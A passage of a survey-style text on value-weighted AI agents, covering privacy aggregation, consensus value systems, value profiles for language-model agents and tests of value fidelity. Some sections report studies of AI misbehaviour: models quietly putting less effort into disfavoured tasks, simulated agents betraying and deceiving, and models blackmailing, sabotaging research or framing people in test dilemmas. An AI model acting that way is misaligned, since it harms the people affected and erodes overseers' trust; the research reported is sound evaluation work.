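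The agent scores each option on every value of every person. It then calculates a loss for each value, which is the value's weight multiplied by how far the option falls short of the best available score, as a fraction of the range from worst to best. $S$ is the sum of all the losses and $R$ is the largest single loss. The agent picks the option with the lowest

$$Q = k\,\frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}} + (1-k)\,\frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

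where $k$ sets the balance between the total and the worst case. With $k = 0.5$, the results are:

| Share with | Frank's losses | Harold's losses | $S$ | $R$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Only Grace | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | **0.17** |

Sharing with everyone has the lowest total loss, but the agent shares only with Grace, which spares Harold a large loss of privacy. If $k$ were above 0.75, the agent would share with everyone. Setting $k$ in Elessar is therefore still a moral choice, much like choosing $p$.

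Ajmeri and colleagues describe $R$ as the worst loss to an individual, but the formula uses the worst loss on one *value*. Frank loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security, a total of 5, compared with Harold's 4 under public sharing. If the rule protected the person with the largest combined loss, the agent would share with everyone. Harold may still have the better claim because he asked Frank not to reveal his location, but that argument is based on consent, not the size of the losses.

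To test the framework, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students about sharing their location in places such as a library, an airport and a drug rehabilitation centre. They used the answers to create 580 simulated agents, which moved between eight places and met co-workers, friends, relatives and strangers. Elessar competed with three simpler strategies:

| Strategy | Average experience | Worst experience in an interaction | Fairness |
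|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Majority's preferred policy | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |
| Phone owner's preferences only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive policy | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |

Fairness is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period. Elessar roughly halved the worst losses without lowering the average. It also had the best worst-case result in three other societies, where most users were respectively cautious, careful and relaxed about privacy. In the relaxed society, following the majority gave a slightly higher average than Elessar (1.387 against 1.383).

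The most restrictive policy produced the worst losses even among cautious users, so a default of maximum privacy did not protect the worst-off. But the researchers assumed that a user's experience worsens as the policy moves away from the one that user prefers, and no real person reported how a decision felt. The sample of 58 students, 81% of them men, is also weak evidence about other populations.

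### Shared values and unacceptable decisions

Elessar avoids a weakness of consensus value systems. Abia Alonso and colleagues point out that agreement on values does not guarantee decisions that people agree with. In the delivery robot example, the weight of 0.55 is as close as possible to the weights of the most distant residents, but it still gives four out of five residents the wrong route.

Abia Alonso and colleagues propose the principle of *minimal decision divergence*. The distance between two value systems would depend on how much their decisions differ, not their numbers. For a participatory budget, it would depend on which projects each value system would fund. For the robot, weights of 0.2 and 0.49 would have a distance of zero, while 0.49 and 0.51 would be far apart. Any consensus below 0.5 would then match the decisions of four residents, and $p = 1$ would select the fast route.

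The designer still has to choose $p$ under this principle. At $p = \infty$ the two routes tie, since each gives at least one resident the wrong decision. The designer also has to know the likely decisions in advance, and new options can change all the distances. Abia Alonso and colleagues have not yet built such a method and warn that the calculation may be too demanding. The method seems most worthwhile for an agent that repeatedly makes the same few kinds of decision.

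### Several agreements instead of one

Another defect of the means and midpoints in the robot example is that no resident holds them. Nobody gives quiet a weight of 0.38 or 0.55. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* similarly warns that a single value system can misrepresent a society's diversity, and its learned clusters are one way to address this.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) forms groups of people while merging their value systems. Each person has a limit on how far an agreement may be from their own scores and weights. A program links people who are within each other's limits. It then repeatedly moves each person's scores and weights towards those of the people they are linked to, while pulling them back towards their original position, and breaks any link that exceeds a limit. The people who remain connected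 share a value system.

People have more influence over the values that matter more to them. This partly solves the problem of the hallway camera, because someone who cares a lot about security has more influence on what security means. If our five residents accepted only small differences, the first four would settle on a weight of about 0.23 for quiet, and the fifth would keep 0.9.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 participants from the Dutch consultation. As the limits were loosened, it produced 45, 8, 3 and finally 1 group. The researchers preferred eight groups, which reduced the average distance between members' weights to 0.08, from 0.25 in a single group. One group ranked becoming a major energy supplier first and another ranked it last, a conflict that a single consensus would have hidden. The European countries formed 11, 2 or 1 groups. Both participants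 and countries were generally closer to their group's agreement than to the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues.

Some of that improvement is automatic, since dividing people into more groups usually brings each person closer to a group's average. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also calculated the limits from the distances between value systems instead of having participants set them, so people in the same group have similar value systems but might not accept a compromise. The limits apply to scores and weights, although they are presented as a way to keep decisions close to those each person would make, so residents at 0.49 and 0.51 would easily join the same group and still want different routes.

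Clusters are most useful when each group can have its own decision. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different energy policies for different areas of the municipality, if the groups live apart. If there can be only one policy, the municipality still has to choose $p$ and combine the value systems, although there are now eight of them instead of 876.

### Deliberation

People can also work out a shared value system by talking. Abia Alonso and colleagues note that a citizens' panel needs no prior estimates of anyone's weights, which suits a municipality that can't afford a large survey. Discussion can bring out arguments that a questionnaire misses, and members agree to a compromise voluntarily instead of being given a calculated one.

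The same panel may reach a different result on another day. Groups can suppress dissent or talk themselves into more extreme positions, and a panel can't include a whole city. The Delphi method reduces the social pressure by having experts answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds, revising their judgements each time, before someone aggregates the final answers.

A group could also combine deliberation with calculation by discussing the groundings and leaving the weights to a formula. Abia Alonso and colleagues cite findings that even an incomplete discussion can produce agreement on what the central concepts mean, which is the part that averaging handles worst. The discussion may also reveal that the list of options is too short. If the resident with the weight of 0.9 explains that she works nights and sleeps until noon, the others may agree to the quiet route in the mornings and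 the fast one for the rest of the day, which no single weight on quiet could have produced.

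## Language-model agents given value profiles

The agents in the earlier sections contain a program that multiplies scores by weights. A language-model agent chooses its actions by generating text and may contain no such program. A designer who wants it to weight safety twice as heavily as speed gives it a *value profile*, a set of weights or priorities, and then has to find out how the profile affects its choices.

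### Three ways to supply a profile

The simplest way to give an agent a value profile is to describe the profile in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. One prompt in *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and continues with Schwartz's definition of power. Other designers write numbers into the prompt, such as 0.9 for self-direction and 0.4 for hedonism.

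Some designers convert a profile's numbers into words before prompting the model. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) gives simulated customers traits such as patience on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model receives only a handwritten description of each trait as low (below 0.35), medium, or high (0.70 and above). People can easily check such prompts, but 0.36 and 0.69 produce the same text, so the difference between them can't affect the agent.

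A designer can also use the profile to score plans. The language model proposes plans, a person or a system estimates how much each plan promotes each value, and a program applies the weights. The arithmetic is exact, but the estimates usually come from a language model too.

The third way is training, which changes the model's parameters so that it tends to produce text expressing certain values. A related method, *activation steering*, adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters.

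*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) compared prompting, steering and training on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. Questionnaire answers from 152 Americans gave each person a score on 19 values from a refined version of Schwartz's theory. The model then advised these people on dilemmas in which values conflict. A second language model rated how strongly each answer expressed each relevant value, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the order of these ratings and the order in the person's profile, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

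| Method | Correlation with the profile | Quality of reasoning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Whole value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Only the most relevant values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Training alone | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Relevant values in the prompt, plus steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
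| Relevant values in the prompt, plus training | 0.522 | 3.41 |

A classifier scores each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program multiplies this by the person's score for the value, measured from that person's own average, and selects the two values with the highest products. Suppose someone scores 1.2 on achievement and 0.5 on security, and the question is half relevant to achievement and fully relevant to security. The products are 0.6 and 0.5. If these are the two highest, the program prompts the model to favour both values, without specifying by how much. The prompt also lists relevant values that the person ranks below average, so that the model gives them less attention. The person's scores therefore determine which values appear in the prompt, but they aren't used as weights after that.

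The model did better when it was given only the relevant values. Irrelevant values don't change how a weighted sum ranks the options, because they add the same amount to each one, but a language model that reads 19 priorities has to work out which ones to ignore. The same pattern appeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where the correlation was 0.354 when the model was given the relevant values and 0.214 when it was given the whole profile.

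These differences are in the wording of advice, not in actions, and human readers found them small. In a check with 51 participants, naming the relevant values in the prompt raised the ratings of those values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. Other people rated the trained model's reasoning at 3.88, above the automatic judge's 3.41, so training may have harmed the reasoning less than the table suggests.

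### Why a written weight may not act as a weight

In a weighted sum, doubling a weight doubles that value's contribution to the total, but a weight given in a prompt has no such fixed effect. It is one of many pieces of text that influence what the model writes next, and the model may treat 0.4 as "some", "less than half" or an unimportant detail.

Several findings suggest that the effect is uneven. *Stable Personas* (2026) gave models descriptions of people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. Observers rated the resulting conversations at 0.35, 15.60 and 20.00 on average, so moving from low to moderate raised the rating more than three times as much as moving from moderate to high. The moderate descriptions also produced the most variable behaviour. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly reports that a model's values at first shift roughly in proportion to the pressure in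 the prompt, then level off.

The size of the effect also depends on the value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that people who put power, status or achievement first got advice that matched their profiles less well than people who put care for others first. They suspect that the model's earlier training made it cautious and considerate, so it more easily follows profiles that fit those tendencies. If so, equal weights on power and benevolence would not have equal influence on the model's advice.

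A model can act on its own preferences without mentioning them. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers told models to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error. Every model persisted longer for some recipients than for others, and its persistence correlated with how much it said it liked the recipient. An agent could therefore choose the option its profile favours and then put little effort into carrying it out.

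*Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) found that how well a prompt controlled a model's values depended on whether the value description addressed the model as "you", where it appeared in the prompt, and whether it defined the value. A designer who moves a profile to another part of the prompt should therefore test the agent again.

### The gym test

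In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) begin with a small test of numerical weights. They told GPT-4o to play an IT professional in a city, with a self-direction score of 0.9 and a hedonism score that they varied from 0.2 to 0.6. The character has spent a long day debugging at a desk, has eaten chips and a heavy burger, and feels groggy and stressed. That evening, the character can go to the gym, have a late meal, go home to sleep, or go to a bar with friends.

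Across 100 trials, GPT-4o chose the gym almost every time when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and 93% of the time when it was 0.6. Zhang and colleagues call this behavioural rigidity. They argue that real people often rest after such a day, even if they value self-direction highly, and that the model gives the dominant value too much influence.

The test doesn't show that the weights failed, because an agent with a weighted sum could behave in the same way. Suppose the gym scores 0.8 on self-direction and 0.1 on hedonism, and the bar scores 0.3 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.9 on self-direction, the totals are

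$$\text{gym} = 0.72 + 0.1h \qquad \text{bar} = 0.27 + 0.8h$$

where $h$ is the weight on hedonism. The bar wins only if $h$ is above about 0.64, so this agent would go to the gym in every trial that Zhang and colleagues ran. To find out whether the weight works, a tester would have to raise hedonism well past 0.6, lower self-direction, and see whether the choice ever changes. The story also favours the gym for reasons unrelated to either value, since someone who has sat all day and eaten junk food might want exercise.

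Whether the rigidity is a fault depends on the agent's purpose. In a simulation of a thousand tired programmers, some should choose to go home and sleep. An assistant that acts for one person should probably make the same choice each time it faces the same situation with the same weights. Zhang and colleagues want to imitate people, but they describe this test as preliminary, and it includes no human answers for comparison.

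### Newer models and other tests

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may respond differently. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 5. Their agent improved a program over 15 sessions and read a file with a short statement of values at the start of each session. The statements covered Schwartz's four broad groups of values. One control group had no values, and another had an irrelevant text of similar length. Each condition had ten runs on each of six tasks, such as packing circles into a square and playing the game 2048.

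Across all tasks, a run with openness values outscored a run without values in about 69% of pairings. A run with conservation values did so in about 37%. The irrelevant text made no detectable difference. On one programming-contest problem, every openness run beat every conservation run. The programs also differed in size, complexity and approach.

The values clearly affected this newer model's work. However, the openness statement included advice to prefer bold changes over safe small ones, so the effect may come from that advice rather than the value behind it. Liang and colleagues also gave each agent only one group of values at a time, so their study can't be used to tell how the model would combine several weighted ones.

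*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against general rigidity, although its model, Llama-3.3-70B, is also from 2024. The agents looked for food at one of nine locations, where higher numbers meant more food and a greater risk from a predator. Agents described as risk-averse chose location 3.11 on average, neutral ones 4.45 and risk-seeking ones 7.18. These averages are in the right order and far apart. However, the descriptions were of attitudes to risk, and Okada and colleagues had picked three well-separated ones out of eight.

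Neither of these studies varies a numerical weight in steps. ValuePlanner's developers did so with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and saw a gradual response across whole plans, as described below.

### The Context-Value-Action architecture

To remedy rigidity, Zhang and colleagues stop asking the language model to judge its own choices. Their Context-Value-Action (CVA) architecture treats an action as the result of a context, which includes the person's history, and the values that context activates. A person may value both self-direction and pleasure, but a hard day can make pleasure more important that evening. Zurek and Mokkas replaced constant weights with weight functions for the same reason.

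The CVA agent chooses an action in three steps:

1. A language model, trained on records of what people did, proposes several actions for the context and value profile.
2. A separate model, the *value verifier*, scores how well each action fits the profile in that context.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

The verifier learned from human behaviour recorded in CVABench, rather than from a language model's descriptions of how, for example, a hedonist behaves. CVABench contains 1.1 million records from 15,571 users of Yelp, Foursquare and Reddit. The researchers held out 10% of the users for testing and asked each agent to reproduce what those people had done. They also measured how much the values expressed in the agents' behaviour varied across the population.

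| Agent | Correct Yelp ratings | Correct places visited | Variation in values compared with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted role-play | 35% | 5% | +10% |
| Prompted reasoning, level 0 | 36% | 4% | +7% |
| Prompted reasoning, level 2 | 43% | 2% | −35% |
| Prompted reasoning, level 4 | 42% | 2% | −41% |
| Trained model without verifier | 43% | 23% | +28% |
| Trained model with verifier (CVA) | 47% | 32% | +1% |

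Prompting the model to reason more about psychology made the simulated people more alike and moved their average values towards the extremes. This is stronger evidence of rigidity than the gym test because it includes real people for comparison.

The comparison between prompting and CVA is less controlled, because the prompted agents used GPT-4o-mini, while the others used Qwen2.5-7B and were trained on many examples of the behaviour they had to predict. Training alone accounts for most of the improvement in predicting places. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where the verifier raised accuracy on both tasks and brought the variation close to the human level. Two of the prompted agents predicted the sentiment of Yelp reviews slightly better than CVA (38% against 36%).

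These results measure how closely agents resemble people, not how faithfully they follow assigned weights. Zhang and colleagues use another language-model tool to infer each person's values from their behaviour, so the verifier learns which actions usually accompany a profile. If many people who value their health skip the gym, an accurate verifier will favour skipping it. This is useful for predicting what a group will do, but a person might want an assistant to help them do better than the group.

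### ValuePlanner

In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses what to do in a simulated home without being given a task. It has access to its value weights, its energy and hunger levels, and the state of 94 objects, such as a bed, a fridge and a dirty table.

The agent, ValuePlanner, has seven values, which the researchers adapted from Schwartz's ten for someone living alone:

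| ValuePlanner's value | Relation to Schwartz's list |
|---|---|
| Physiological security (food, rest, comfort) | One part of security |
| Environmental security (a safe, orderly home) | Another part of security |
| Hedonism | Unchanged |
| Stimulation | Unchanged |
| Achievement | Unchanged |
| Stewardship (caring for the home and its contents) | Benevolence and conformity merged |
| Enrichment (turning routine activities into rituals) | New, with part of self-direction |

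Zhang and colleagues dropped power, tradition and universalism because the home contains no other people. The remaining values overlap a lot. Tidying a room promotes both stewardship and environmental security, and the definition of enrichment also mentions tidying before relaxing. They found a strong positive correlation between the gains in stewardship and environmental security, which they present as agreement with Schwartz's theory. The correlation also means that a profile with moderate weights on several values can favour housework, through the double counting described earlier.

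**Choosing subgoals.** A language model called the generator reads the weights and the state of the home and proposes a sequence of subgoals. Each subgoal describes a lasting result, such as "the cup is full", and not the steps that lead to it. A second model, the critic, looks for wasted effort, such as two trips where one would be enough, and for a sequence with a higher weighted gain. The generator then revises its proposal. The two models repeat this four times in the main experiments.

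A conventional symbolic planner called Fast Downward searches for actions that achieve each subgoal. To fill the cup, it might plan to walk to the cup, pick it up, walk to the tap and switch it on. It uses explicit rules about what each action requires and changes, in the style of the STRIPS language that Wyner and colleagues use, so its plans can't include walking through a closed door or drinking from an empty cup. If the language model proposes an impossible subgoal, the search fails. Zhang and colleagues describe such a failure as proof that the subgoal is unreachable, but they limit each search to 15 seconds, so a search for a reachable subgoal could also fail by running out of time.

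After each subgoal succeeds or fails, a language model reviews the rest of the plan. It can repair a faulty subgoal or combine two errands.

An evaluation program scores the finished run by its weighted value gain:

$$\Delta V = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(w_1 \Delta V_{1,t} + w_2 \Delta V_{2,t} + \dots + w_7 \Delta V_{7,t}\big)$$

Here $\Delta V_{i,t}$ is the gain on value $i$ at step $t$ and ranges from −10 to 10. Gains depend on the situation, so reading in a dark room brings less enrichment than reading with the light on. They also shrink with repetition, so the agent can't earn a high score by wiping the same table all day.

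No program uses this weighted sum to choose the plan. The generator, critic and adjustment step all run on GPT-4.1 and receive the weights as text, with instructions to maximise the total. A program multiplies gains by weights only after the run, so ValuePlanner still depends on GPT-4.1 to apply the weights when choosing a plan.

### What ValuePlanner's results show

The researchers created five profiles and tested each from a rested start and an exhausted start, which gave ten scenarios. They compared ValuePlanner with four other designs that had the same descriptions of the values. ReAct chooses one subgoal at a time. Plan-and-Solve writes a complete plan and follows it. Reflexion does the same but repairs the plan after a failure. D2A writes three plans and picks the best.

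| Agent | Value gain | Preference alignment | Kinds of action used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.27 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.50 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.60 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.10 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.07 |

ValuePlanner's value gain was 43% higher than the next best agent's. Preference alignment comes closer to measuring how faithfully an agent's behaviour reflects its value profile. The researchers tell a language model to ignore the weights and guess the order of the agent's values from its behaviour alone, then compare this guess with the true order. The methods score almost the same on this measure, and the simplest, ReAct, scores highest, so ValuePlanner's behaviour didn't reflect its profile any better than the other agents' did.

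The number of different actions supports the same conclusion. Each agent's value gain divided by the number of kinds of action it used is between 1.05 and 1.18 for all five agents, and ValuePlanner's 1.06 is near the bottom of that range. Because the gain is summed over the whole run, an agent can raise it by doing more worthwhile things, even if they don't suit its profile especially well.

The critic seems to be responsible for most of the lead. The value gain was 12.42 without it, close to the other designs, and rose to 14.61 with two rounds of criticism and 17.08 with four. The adjustment step is harder to justify, because removing it raised the average gain to 18.30, although that difference is small compared with the variation between scenarios. Fewer executions failed with the step (2.97%) than without it (5.13%). Zhang and colleagues say its main benefit is a more coherent plan with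 fewer unnecessary trips, but they report no measurement of either.

The language model GPT-5-thinking estimated the gains. The critic used almost the same definitions of the values and was meant to raise the same total, so ValuePlanner had four rounds to improve its plans against criteria similar to those used to score them. GPT-5-thinking may also give higher scores to plans that look purposeful to a language model.

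Two small human studies address this concern. In one, 13 people compared pairs of runs and said which fulfilled each value better. Their answers correlated strongly with the model's scores across 20 comparisons, which supports using the scores to rank runs. In the other, people watched 16 of ValuePlanner's runs and guessed the order of the agent's values, with three guesses per run. They did clearly better than chance, so the profiles had a visible effect. But they saw no runs by the other agents, so the study doesn't show whether people would find ValuePlanner more faithful than ReAct.

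The most direct evidence about the weights comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers started from the same state each time and shifted weight from hedonism to stewardship in steps of 0.1. As the weight shifted, so did the gains, showing a clear trade-off between the two values. A day at home allows time for both cleaning and games, so a small change in weight can change the mixture. The tired programmer in the gym test had to pick a single activity, which makes an abrupt switch much more likely.

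### Value profiles in a community

A profile that works in one agent may have different effects when many agents share it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a third team despite the similar names, studied this in *Human Values Matter* using CIVA, a simulated community of GPT-4o agents. The main experiments start with 25 agents and three factories. Every day each agent chooses a factory, receives an equal share of its output and uses up about one unit of resources. An agent that runs out is removed. Agents can also send messages, give resources away, spend resources to create a new agent, propose to merge factories, or attack another agent, which is eliminated if the attack succeeds.

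The share of a factory's capacity that its workers can use depends on their number, $n$:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3(n - 6)}}$$

The three factories have a combined capacity of 25. If the agents divide evenly among them, the efficiency is about 0.67 and each agent receives an average of 0.67 units a day, too little to live on. If they merge everything into one factory and all work there, each receives almost exactly 1 unit. The community is therefore short of resources from the start, and cooperation is one of the few ways to overcome the shortage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes cooperative values more important than they would be in a setting with more resources.

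For each of Schwartz's ten values, one prompt told agents to hold the value and another told them to reject it. The prompt against benevolence, for example, told the agent to be indifferent to others' needs and focus on its own advantage, which reverses the value rather than giving it zero weight. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, GPT-4o's average for every value was at least 5.89 with the prompt to hold it and at most 1.27 with the prompt to reject it.

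They also had side effects. Schwartz's theory predicts which other values should rise or fall when one changes, and the agents' answers followed these predictions only about half the time. Zhang and colleagues call this consistency high, but changes in random directions would score about the same. An experiment nominally about benevolence may therefore have changed several values at once.

When all the agents rejected benevolence or security, the population quickly collapsed. Promoting power or stimulation kept it low. Rejecting tradition led to a brief boom, apparently because agents formed new partnerships and accepted newcomers more readily. Conformity made little difference.

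The researchers also estimated how close the community was to collapse. It tends to recover if its population is above a certain threshold and die out if it is below. The gap between this threshold and the stable population was 19.0 agents without value prompts. It shrank to 5.4 when half the agents rejected benevolence and to 11.2 when half rejected power, and grew to 21.4 when half rejected tradition.

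GPT-5 read the logs and counted behaviours such as betrayal and deception. Across runs, promoting power correlated with both (0.87). This isn't very surprising, since the prompt told agents to pursue dominance and described strength as the basis of survival. Less predictably, benevolence went with more flattery (0.79), and tradition with more cooperation (0.93), even though tradition held back population growth. Agents that rejected power didn't form a healthy community either. In the logs, they enforced equality so strictly that they had little incentive to expand, and their numbers declined.

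Each condition had only three runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The general patterns also appeared with Mistral Medium, and the effect of benevolence held in a community of 100 agents. GPT-4o and this version of Mistral Medium are now old, and newer models might cooperate better or follow the hostile prompts less readily.

The share of agents with a given profile also mattered, though its effect was often not proportional. Average population dropped abruptly when about a quarter of the agents rejected benevolence. The average population was nearly twice as high when all the agents held benevolence as when three quarters did. A designer who tests a profile only in one agent, or in a community where everyone has it, could miss such a threshold, so mixed populations need to be tested separately.

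## Testing whether an agent acts on the values it was given

Testers mostly look for mistakes in the program, training or grounding when an agent calculates a weighted sum. For a language model with a value profile in its prompt, they first have to find out whether the weights affect its behaviour at all. The same four checks work for both kinds of agent: changing a weight, inferring the weights from behaviour, moving the agent to unfamiliar situations, and comparing its statements with its actions.

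### Changing one weight

The simplest check is to raise one weight, keep the others in the same proportions to each other, and run the agent again from the same starting state. If the agent maximises a weighted sum, its expected total on that value can't fall. A fall would mean that the agent had given up some of that value for gains on the others, which now count for relatively less. Any such exchange that is worthwhile at the new weights was even more worthwhile at the old ones, so the agent would already have made it. The simulated firefighter passes this check, because each increase in its weight on professionalism led it to an action that scored higher on that value.

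The rule applies to averages. A language model can make different choices from the same prompt, so the tester needs many runs at each setting.

Sometimes the agent's choice doesn't change when the weights do, which may not be a fault. All the weights tried may lie on the same side of the point where the choice should switch, as in the gym test. It is better to calculate that point from the alignment scores, then test weights on both sides of it. If the choice still doesn't switch, the program may have converted the weight into words, so the model never received the number. The model's earlier training may also override the prompt.

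A change in the wrong direction is more serious. A trained agent may have had too little practice at that weight, or the grounding may have a reversed sign, as in uHelp's printed fairness formula. An error in a formula won't show up if the same formula is used to check the agent, so the check needs a separate measure, such as a count of the hours each member gave and received.

The agent may also move in the right direction on one value while its other values change in ways the weights don't explain, as in the CIVA community. A useful control is to change something irrelevant in the prompt, such as the character's hometown. If behaviour shifts as much as it did when the weight was changed, the weight probably wasn't the cause.

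### Inferring the weights from behaviour

In the second check, one person assigns the weights and another, who hasn't seen them, estimates them from the agent's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning can recover numerical weights if the alignment scores are known. With language-model agents, testers often recover only a ranking of the values, as in ValuePlanner's preference-alignment score, and then need to measure how closely it matches the assigned ranking.

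*Kendall's tau* does this by comparing the values two at a time. Suppose the assigned weights are 0.4 for safety, 0.3 for fairness, 0.2 for privacy and 0.1 for speed, and the inferred order is safety, privacy, fairness, speed. Four values make six pairs. The two orders disagree about fairness and privacy and agree about the other five pairs, so

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{5 - 1}{6} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.67$$

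Identical orders score 1, reversed orders score −1, and random guesses average 0. With so few values, a good score is easy to get by luck, so the tester should repeat the check with many different profiles. Four of the 24 possible orders score 0.67 or more, which means a random guess does this well one time in six.

An agent can also get a high score when the strengths of its values are wrong. Suppose it behaves as if its weights were 0.85, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. Their order matches the assigned order, so tau is 1. But if one option scores 1 on safety and 0 on everything else, and another scores the reverse, the assigned weights favour the second by 0.6 to 0.4, while the agent takes the first by 0.85 to 0.15. Tau also counts all swaps equally, although confusing the top two values will usually do more damage than confusing the bottom two. I would therefore trust tau less than a direct test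 of how well the assigned weights predict the agent's choices, especially in close cases.

An agent can act on the values it was given and still score low, because it may be impossible to infer the agent's weights from its choices in the test environment, as with the simulated drivers in Shanghai. To rule this out, the tester can run the same estimate on a simple program that maximises the weighted sum. If the method can't recover that program's weights, the problem is with the test.

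### Agent-ValueBench

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of this kind. It has 394 environments, each a program with its own data, rules and tools for reading and changing that data. One language-model agent looked for faults in the programs and another repaired them. Psychologists then reviewed the results.

Each of the 4,335 tasks puts two values in conflict without naming either. The instructions read like an ordinary work order, and the conflict comes from limits on time, resources or risk. In an invented example, an agent has to clear a backlog of refund requests before a deadline. It could start with the most distressed customers, which favours care, or follow the official order, which favours authority. Either approach can complete the task. The designers wrote a model trajectory for each value and avoided tasks in which one early decision would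 settle all the later ones.

A language model then judges the full record of the run. For each value, it scores several items as 0, 1 or 2, and each item has a weight $w$ from 1 to 5. With item scores $y$, the agent's *adherence* to the value in that task is

$$10 \times \frac{\sum w y}{2 \sum w}$$

Two items with weights 3 and 1 and scores 2 and 1 would give 10 × 7/8 = 8.75. The judge scores the two values separately, so an agent can do well on both. Dong and colleagues rank an agent's values by noting which value scored higher in each task and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results.

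The 14 models tested came from ten families and included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Without an assigned profile, the models had similar priorities. Care or loyalty came first among the five moral foundations for 11 models, and privacy was in the bottom two of 14 everyday values for all of them. These results show the default tendencies that an assigned profile has to override, but they don't measure how faithfully a model follows a profile.

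Dong and colleagues then tested fidelity in three of the models. They gave each model an order of values as far as possible from its usual one, either in the prompt or as a *skill*, a set of instructions built into the agent's *harness* (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent). The prompt contained the same material as the skill.

In each model's best harness, the skill put an average of 3.7 of the five moral foundations in exactly the assigned position, compared with 1.3 for the prompt. A random order gets one right on average, so the prompt barely beat chance on this measure. However, the comparison uses the best of several harnesses for the skill and only the simplest one for the prompt. The published rankings also cover seven combinations of model and harness in which both methods were tried. These are the average values of Kendall's tau between the assigned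 order and the agent's behaviour:

| Method | Five moral foundations | Schwartz's ten values |
|---|---|---|
| No assigned order | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Prompt | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Skill | 0.60 | −0.17 |

The skill was clearly better with five values, even on equal terms, but it had almost no advantage with ten, where the agents still contradicted the assigned order on 59% of pairs. This may be because all three assigned orders put security and universalism at the bottom, while the models usually put them near the top. Even with the skill, one of those two values came first in four of the seven combinations.

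The skill produced one perfect order, for GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness. Care came first, as intended, but the agent's average adherence was lower for care (5.7) than for authority (6.4) or purity (6.9). Tau can fail to reflect such differences because the ranking is based on which value won each task, and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

### Unfamiliar situations

An agent may pass both checks only because the tests resemble the cases its designers used to train or adjust it. Such an agent typically follows its profile in familiar cases and returns to its default behaviour elsewhere. This is possible because different values can fit the same training examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by training models on different documents about their intended behaviour, then giving them identical further training on examples. The models could end up with different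 values, and a tester who used only cases like the shared examples might have missed the difference.

A new harness also counts as an unfamiliar situation. When Dong and colleagues moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the simplest harness to OpenClaw, its adherence to conformity rose from 5.5 to 8.1. The Codex harness lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 6.0 to 3.3 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.2 to 7.7, so testers can't apply the same correction to every model. Scores differed by more than one point in 74% of 93 such comparisons.

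Dong and colleagues say that these differences are comparable to those between model families. But they compare scores on single values with each model's average over many values, and averages vary less. With just over 60,000 runs in total, there was probably about one run per model and task, so some of the differences may be chance. Even so, it makes sense to test an agent in the harness it will use.

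The best evidence on whether trained values carry over comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They worked with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a document that describes how Claude should behave and has no numerical weights. Their tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training:

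| Extra training | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice data were the least like the test, since the model talked to a user but took no actions. They were also about 28 times smaller than the largest set of dilemmas resembling the test. The model trained on the advice did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misconduct in audits outside it. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misconduct was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution.

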